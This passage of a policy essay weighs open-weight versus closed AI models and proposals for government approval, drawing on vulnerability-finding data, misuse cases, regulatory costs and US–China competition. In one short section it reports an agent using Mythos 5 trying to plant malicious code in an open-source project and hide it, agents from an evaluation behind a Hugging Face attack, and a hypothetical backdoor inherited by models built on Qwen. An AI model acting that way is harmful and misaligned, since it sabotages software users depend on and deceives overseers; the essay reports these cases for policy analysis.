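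Criminals also like being able to use open models without permission. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted in one month to a single dark-web forum for child sexual abuse. It judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal and found that offenders were using openly available image models. WormGPT, a chatbot offered to criminals the same year for writing fraudulent emails, was built on the open model GPT-J, according to its seller.

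Criminals misuse closed models too, but the public record probably overstates closed models' share of misuse. Anthropic could see activity on its own service, which allowed it to uncover a large espionage campaign that used its models and to close the accounts. If the attackers had used downloaded weights, no company would have had records of their activity. Simply counting known cases therefore can't show whether open or closed models cause more harm.

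### Finding flaws and fixing them

If everyone can find software flaws faster, the effect on security depends on how fast people fix them. The best evidence comes from Mythos, a closed model from Anthropic. Since April 2026, Anthropic has given selected organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing so they can secure their software. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws itself.

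Anthropic (2026) reports that its models had found 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, some without an outside review. It knew of fixes for 629 of the reported flaws, about one in eight.

Critics count even fewer fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites the security firm VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 others reported to maintainers. VulnCheck uses the status in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's own total includes every flaw that maintainers have since fixed, even if they never replied to the report (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

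The increase in fixes depends heavily on the measure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 15 more fixes between early September and early November. On Anthropic's measure, the total rose by 208, from 421 to 629. But the ledger shows that Anthropic sent maintainers nearly 2,800 more reports over the same period, so reports increased by more than fixes on either measure. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and Anthropic both have an interest in the subject.

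Some of the reports did not need a fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports because they were not vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and had nine left to assess. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a group of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3%. Someone has to check each report before fixing anything, and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, as OpenSSL did. Large companies can move faster. Anthropic says one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual.

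These figures support Amodei's side of the argument, at least for the first months after a jump in ability. Publishing a model as good as Mythos would greatly increase the number of people who could find flaws but not the number of maintainers. Attackers would not have to wait for a maintainer to reply, and they might well find the same flaws. Anthropic's ledger lists more than 1,600 duplicates, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people find a flaw while a report of it is waiting.

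However, VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. Maintainers could also use an open model to check reports and write fixes without paying a closed developer. With a few months' warning before its release, they could do much of that work first.

### Single points of failure

The letter's claim about single points of failure is partly right. A closed model can fail all its customers at once, as happened in June when the US export directive led Anthropic to disable two models. Closed models can also be dangerous even if nobody steals or publishes them. The evaluation group METR reported in August that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack were OpenAI's and came from a cybersecurity evaluation. MacCarthy describes a case from UK AISI in which an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source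 project and then hide what it had done, much like Jia Tan.

Having many copies of one open model protects against outages, but not against a fault that all the copies share. If one of Alibaba's popular Qwen models contained a hidden backdoor, models built on it could inherit the backdoor, and nobody could fix them all. The developer of a closed model can fix such a fault in one place. Protecting against shared faults would take several independently trained models, whether open or closed.

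The letter's argument is stronger when applied to stolen weights. If a thief copies a closed model, attackers have it while most defenders don't. Publishing the weights avoids that imbalance, but so would better protection against theft, without giving the model to other attackers.

### Biological attack

The letter discusses attackers only in cybersecurity. Amodei's main objection concerns biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Developing a defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up the development and rollout of Covid-19 vaccines.

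Vaccines take much longer to deliver than software fixes. A maintainer can write a fix in a day and send it to a million computers at almost no cost. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, but trials took most of a year and manufacturing took longer. Giving every laboratory a better model would speed up the design stage, which was already fast.

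It is less certain how much a model would help an attacker who also needs laboratory skill. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but not that its answer would have worked.

Amodei wants tests before release to settle whether attackers or defenders gain more, but they can settle only part of that question. Evaluators can measure how much a model helps a novice with laboratory work or how many software flaws it finds, but not how quickly hospitals will install fixes or how many people will try to use the model for harm. Reviewers would have to estimate those from experience with earlier releases.

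### Transparency of the model, its training and its evaluator

A model may be called transparent because its weights are public, its training is documented, or outsiders can check how it was tested. Researchers can probe Kimi K3's weights, but they can't search its training data for poisoned or dangerous documents, as they can with Apertus. People need the training data to check that the weights match their supposed source, just as they need the xz repository to check the xz package. Even with the data, repeating the training of a large model would cost far more than rebuilding a program.

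A developer can be open about its model while the evaluator is secretive. The US benchmark for covered frontier models is classified, so outsiders can't judge whether it measures the right abilities or whether the threshold makes sense. If models were validated this way, the public would have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer.

Evaluators need some secrecy, because developers could train on published test questions and attackers could learn from detailed results. Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when everything except its key is public, suggests which parts to keep secret. The questions are like the key, so an evaluator can keep them secret and replace them if they leak. It can publish its methods, its threshold and the kind of attacker it assumes, since a good test should still work when developers know these.

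An evaluator could also prove later that it had not changed its secret material. Anthropic does this with unpublished software flaws by publishing a hash of each flaw's details, which anyone can check against the details when they come out. A government evaluator could publish hashes of its questions and results on the day of a decision and release the contents once they were harmless. The public would have to wait until then to check them.

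### Marginal risk

Both sides can accept much of this evidence and still disagree about a particular release, because they compare the release with different baselines. Marginal risk is the expected harm if a developer publishes a model, minus the expected harm if it doesn't. Suppose criminals manage 100 break-ins a year with existing tools and would manage 110 with a new model. The model adds ten break-ins, even if criminals use it in all 110. If defenders could also use it to prevent 15 break-ins, publishing it would reduce the total to 95.

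Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 that researchers who warn about open models should name the threat, then establish how much harm occurs and how well defences work without open models. The researchers should then show how much risk open models add and say how easily defenders could adapt. This comparison guards against blaming a model for information that anyone can find with a search engine.

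The following table applies the idea to four imagined releases. The last column is a judgement, not a rule that any government has adopted.

| Open-weight release | Added risk | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than existing open models | Almost none | Publish |
| About equal to Kimi K3 in hacking | Small, because K3 is already available | Publish |
| First to equal Mythos in hacking | Large at first, then smaller as people fix flaws | Delay while defenders prepare |
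| First to give novices real help with a dangerous virus | Large and lasting | Withhold the weights or remove the knowledge |

The benefits of publishing shrink in the same way as the risks, because a defender who already has K3 gains little from another equally capable model. The security argument for publishing is therefore strongest for a model that can do something new, which is also when a mistake would do the most harm.

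A rule based on marginal risk can also permit a large increase in danger through small steps. If each release is allowed to raise attackers' success by 5% over what is already available, ten successive releases could raise it by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date. But if a foreign developer had already published an equally dangerous model, the regulator would block a release that added almost no danger. It would make more sense to judge individual releases against the tools currently available, and to use the comparison with the fixed date to decide how much to spend on defence.

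## Central control, competition and dependence

Critics of government approval say a central authority could abuse its power, burden small publishers and push users towards foreign models.

### Political misuse

An authority that can stop a release can also demand something in return for its consent. The US Federal Communications Commission judges takeovers of broadcasters by the "public interest", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any request. In July 2025 it approved Skydance's takeover of Paramount, which owns the television network CBS, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias.

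Governments already try to influence what AI models output. China's filing system tests chatbots against "core socialist values", and Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that these controls spread abroad with Chinese models. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in July 2025 telling federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral models. A company that ignores the order can still sell to other customers, but it would have to comply if an approval authority set the same requirement.

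Critics also fear that a central authority could use its power to punish developers. On 11 June 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for binding AI regulation, and a day later the Commerce Department issued a directive against two Anthropic models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). No public evidence shows that the essay prompted the directive, but an authority that decides in private will find it hard to disprove such a suspicion.

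The usual answer is procedure: published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal.

Published criteria limit what officials can ask about. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would confine review to biological weapons, hacking, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three. None of these would give an official who disliked a model's politics grounds to refuse it. The EU's code of practice also covers harmful manipulation, which is a real danger but much closer to politics.

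A deadline stops officials from blocking a release by ignoring it, but only if a missed deadline counts as approval. Written reasons for each decision let outsiders check whether similar models got similar treatment. If the evidence is classified, the authority should still have to publish a summary, because otherwise it could use secrecy to hide a weak case.

Appeals are often too slow to help. GLM-5.2 was the leading open-weight model for about a month before Kimi K3 overtook it, so a publisher that won its case after six months might no longer have a model that anybody wanted. Anthropic's framework is a better option because it requires the agency to sue the developer. A court could allow an emergency restriction, which would lapse after a set period unless the court upheld it. The agency would also need one of four listed grounds, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding that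 the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, and could not act on its own view of the risk. This would shift much of the power to the evaluators, so their independence from developers would matter even more.

None of these safeguards covers an informal request. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, it issued no order that OpenAI could have appealed. A developer that expects to submit another model next year has good reason to comply quietly. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress views the officials dislike, but a company has to be willing to sue. Congress could also require the authority to publish every request it makes to a developer.

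The best reply to the political objection is that American officials already have much of this power in a cruder form. In 2026 they used export controls, a supply-chain designation and informal requests against AI companies. A statute with narrow grounds and a role for the courts could reduce their discretion, if it also stopped them from using the older powers for the same purpose.

### Costs and delay

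There seems to be no good public figure for the cost of validating a frontier model, so the nearest comparisons come from other regulated products. In the 2025 financial year, the FDA charged $24,335 to review an ordinary application to clear a medical device, or $6,084 for a small business. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the quality management system that the AI Act requires for high-risk AI systems, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A review fee is therefore likely to be a small part of the total cost of validation.

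Review times vary even more. The voluntary US review allows up to 30 days of access, while Tidepool waited about two years for the FDA to clear its insulin app. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* puts the typical time for a new drug at seven to eight years and criticizes this as too slow. This suggests that an approval system can become this slow even when it starts with good intentions.

Fixed costs are hardest for small publishers to bear. Suppose validation costs $1 million, the minimum computing budget that OpenAI assumed for a hypothetical attacker. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but half the annual budget of a university group with $2 million. Volunteers could not afford it. A large company can also sell its other models while it waits, whereas a start-up with one model has to keep paying its staff without that income.

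Some of the money would probably be wasted. Although he wants more regulation, Amodei writes that if a company commits to a rigid list of safety requirements, those that matter very little can easily take up 95% of its compliance effort. The figure is his impression from Anthropic's own voluntary policies rather than a measurement.

Supporters reply that a threshold would exempt almost everyone who couldn't afford validation. Anthropic's proposal covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* says this covers only a few companies. Apertus 1.5 is below the computing threshold, so its developers would be exempt. Hobbyists who fine-tune models would be exempt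 too.

This mostly answers the objection about publishers' costs, but it creates a gap in safety. A start-up with little revenue that spent $300 million on a model as good at hacking as Mythos would be exempt. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may need less computing power over time and suggests adding a capability threshold. That would bring some small developers back under the rule, and the government would then have to pay for their tests or accept that some could not publish.

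The threshold also doesn't protect small users of large companies' models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers that used a single family of language models. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 22% of them and made up half of the open-weight choices. A university laboratory would not pay to validate a model like Qwen, but it would lose a research tool if the validation requirement led the publisher to stop releasing models openly.

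Large companies may welcome rules that they can afford and their rivals cannot. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state AI laws that passed match what the industry already did, while stricter bills failed. This fits the theory of capture, although legislators may simply have chosen rules they knew companies could follow. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly complains that OpenAI's plan specifies how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it specifies the thresholds, tests and assessors.

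### Dependence on foreign models

Chinese models already lead in open weights. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 leading open models, found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026. Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share of downloads on its site at 41% over a year. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because automated systems can fetch the same file thousands of times. But the study of research papers shows the same pattern. Among papers that relied on one model family, Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use, and OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared in 0.7% of the papers.

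American companies use Chinese models too. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation that covered Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. They found that Chinese open-weight models are widespread in the US economy, mainly because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

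Many governments want models that no foreign supplier can switch off. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they are building their model, 23 build at least partly on an existing open-weight model. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, says that countries increasingly see open weights as the most practical way to avoid being tied to one vendor.

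The June directive against Anthropic strengthened that argument. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 within days as a model any company could download and run itself, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. The Commerce Department later reversed its decision on Fable 5. But Saif Khan, a policy expert, predicted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would now lean towards Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin".

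Critics of US restrictions expect them to help China. Brookings warns that rules penalising open weights would cede leadership in open models to other countries, and Just Security, a law and policy site, has published a similar argument against shutting down American open-weight development. Both arguments are right about harsh rules, but a test that lasts a few weeks is a much smaller burden. According to the Atlantic Council, the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories since 2025. China took that lead while the United States had no mandatory review. A better explanation for it is that the top American companies chose to sell access to their best models rather than release the weights.

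Testing might even help American models compete abroad. CNAS wants the US government to promote open-weight models to its partners, but only those that have passed rigorous evaluations. A ministry choosing a model for its hospitals could see a passed evaluation as a reason to choose an American model. An August 2026 article in Just Security points out that a DeepSeek model never refused CAISI's requests for help with hacking or online fraud.

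A national authority can't hold back an ability that others supply. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one supplier controls a capability or only decides who can get it easily. By September 2026 there was a partial answer for hacking. The House committees report that an American developer found Z.ai's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks by itself. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Withholding it therefore gave defenders about five months of useful time, but not permanent control.

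### China's own gate

Users who choose Chinese weights to avoid US control may find that China restricts them too. When Z.ai and Moonshot published their models in the summer, no Chinese rule was known to require permission. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover running a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not foreign access to a model through an online service. A country seeking independence would want the weights, but under these controls it might get only online access.

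Six days later, an account linked to Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). China may therefore be building an approval system for open weights before the United States does. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published the same month, treats the draft controls as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) presents them as a sign that Beijing could stop the flow of open models but has not chosen to.

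China cannot withdraw weights that a foreign government already has on its own servers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that open weights therefore give a government more control than any vendor's service does. But the government would still depend on China for better versions. A second Lawfare article compares this dependence with Ethiopia's reliance on Chinese telephone equipment, which it bought cheaply. Ethiopia needed years, and a rival Chinese supplier, to recover its bargaining position.

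The House committees draw the same comparison with Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment Congress set aside $5 billion to replace. Models should be easier to replace, since the committees describe the work as taking months rather than years. But users need alternatives, and if both Washington and Beijing can hold back open releases, models from third countries, such as France's Mistral Large 4 and Switzerland's Apertus, become more valuable even when they are less capable.

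### When companies decide alone

Without a public authority, a few companies decide which models are released and who can use them. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, OpenAI published gpt-oss despite its own finding about biological risk, and Moonshot released K3 on its own schedule. A hospital that has to defend itself against attacks that use these models had no say in these decisions. Publishing a model's weights spreads power over it, but one company still decides whether to publish them.

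Amodei says that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He cites the East India Company, a private business that came to rule much of India. Anthropic has an independent trust that is supposed to hold it to its mission, but the company designed this check itself.

A rule about publication would also miss models that nobody publishes. In its statement on open weights, Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret solely for its army. An American company could also keep its most capable model for its own use. Anthropic's framework partly covers such internal models by requiring developers to report on those that are substantially riskier than the models they sell.

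### The aviation proposal

Amodei wants to regulate frontier AI as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A government agency or an authorised private body would test the most capable models for the four listed risks, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. In his essay, he also asks for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The framework published with the essay is more tentative, presenting the power to block as a range of options and suggesting that governments could begin with a lighter version.

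Aviation offers mixed evidence for requiring approval before release. Flying is very safe, but the FAA can take five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft. It also lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of those planes crashed, killing 346 people, before the FAA grounded the type in March 2019. Nobody could withdraw an open-weight model after its first accident, so the analogy justifies testing open-weight models more carefully than closed ones.

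This is also why critics suspect Amodei of serving his company. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could act against a model that still poses a significant risk "as deployed", with its safeguards active. Anthropic's filters would count in its favour, while an open-weight publisher with an equally capable model could fail because it lacks them. The unfiltered model would be more dangerous, but the rule would still favour Anthropic's business. Anthropic would also have less new work than some rivals, because it already publishes many of the reports that the framework would require.

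Other parts of the proposal count against the charge. The framework would apply to Anthropic and exempt small competitors. It says that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted to shield itself would probably have asked for the opposite. Amodei may well believe in the rule and also profit from it, so legislators should judge the text rather than his motives. They could make the rule fairer by giving a closed model credit for its filters only if the developer can show that thieves and insiders are unlikely to get the weights, because a stolen model, like an open one, can be run without those filters.

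### Problems that design cannot remove

A badly designed authority could use secret criteria, show favouritism, charge high fees, create long queues and write tests to suit closed models. Congress could avoid many of these faults by setting narrow grounds for blocking a release, funding small developers and requiring the agency to go to court. Informal pressure is harder to prevent, but officials can apply it whether or not an approval system exists.

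Any validation that can stop a release has other drawbacks. The publisher has to wait, and someone has to judge the model from incomplete evidence. Some of those judgements will be wrong, and The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that an open model that "clears a badly drawn line" spreads around the world.

A national authority also can't stop uploads abroad without help from other governments. Such cooperation may be more plausible than it was. The Wire China reports that in a July speech President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI but also called for monitoring and early-warning systems to keep the technology secure. Earlier that month, China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by banning public release. Beijing may care more about keeping an advantage than about preventing attacks,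 but both governments now have a reason to find out what a model can do before its developer posts the weights.
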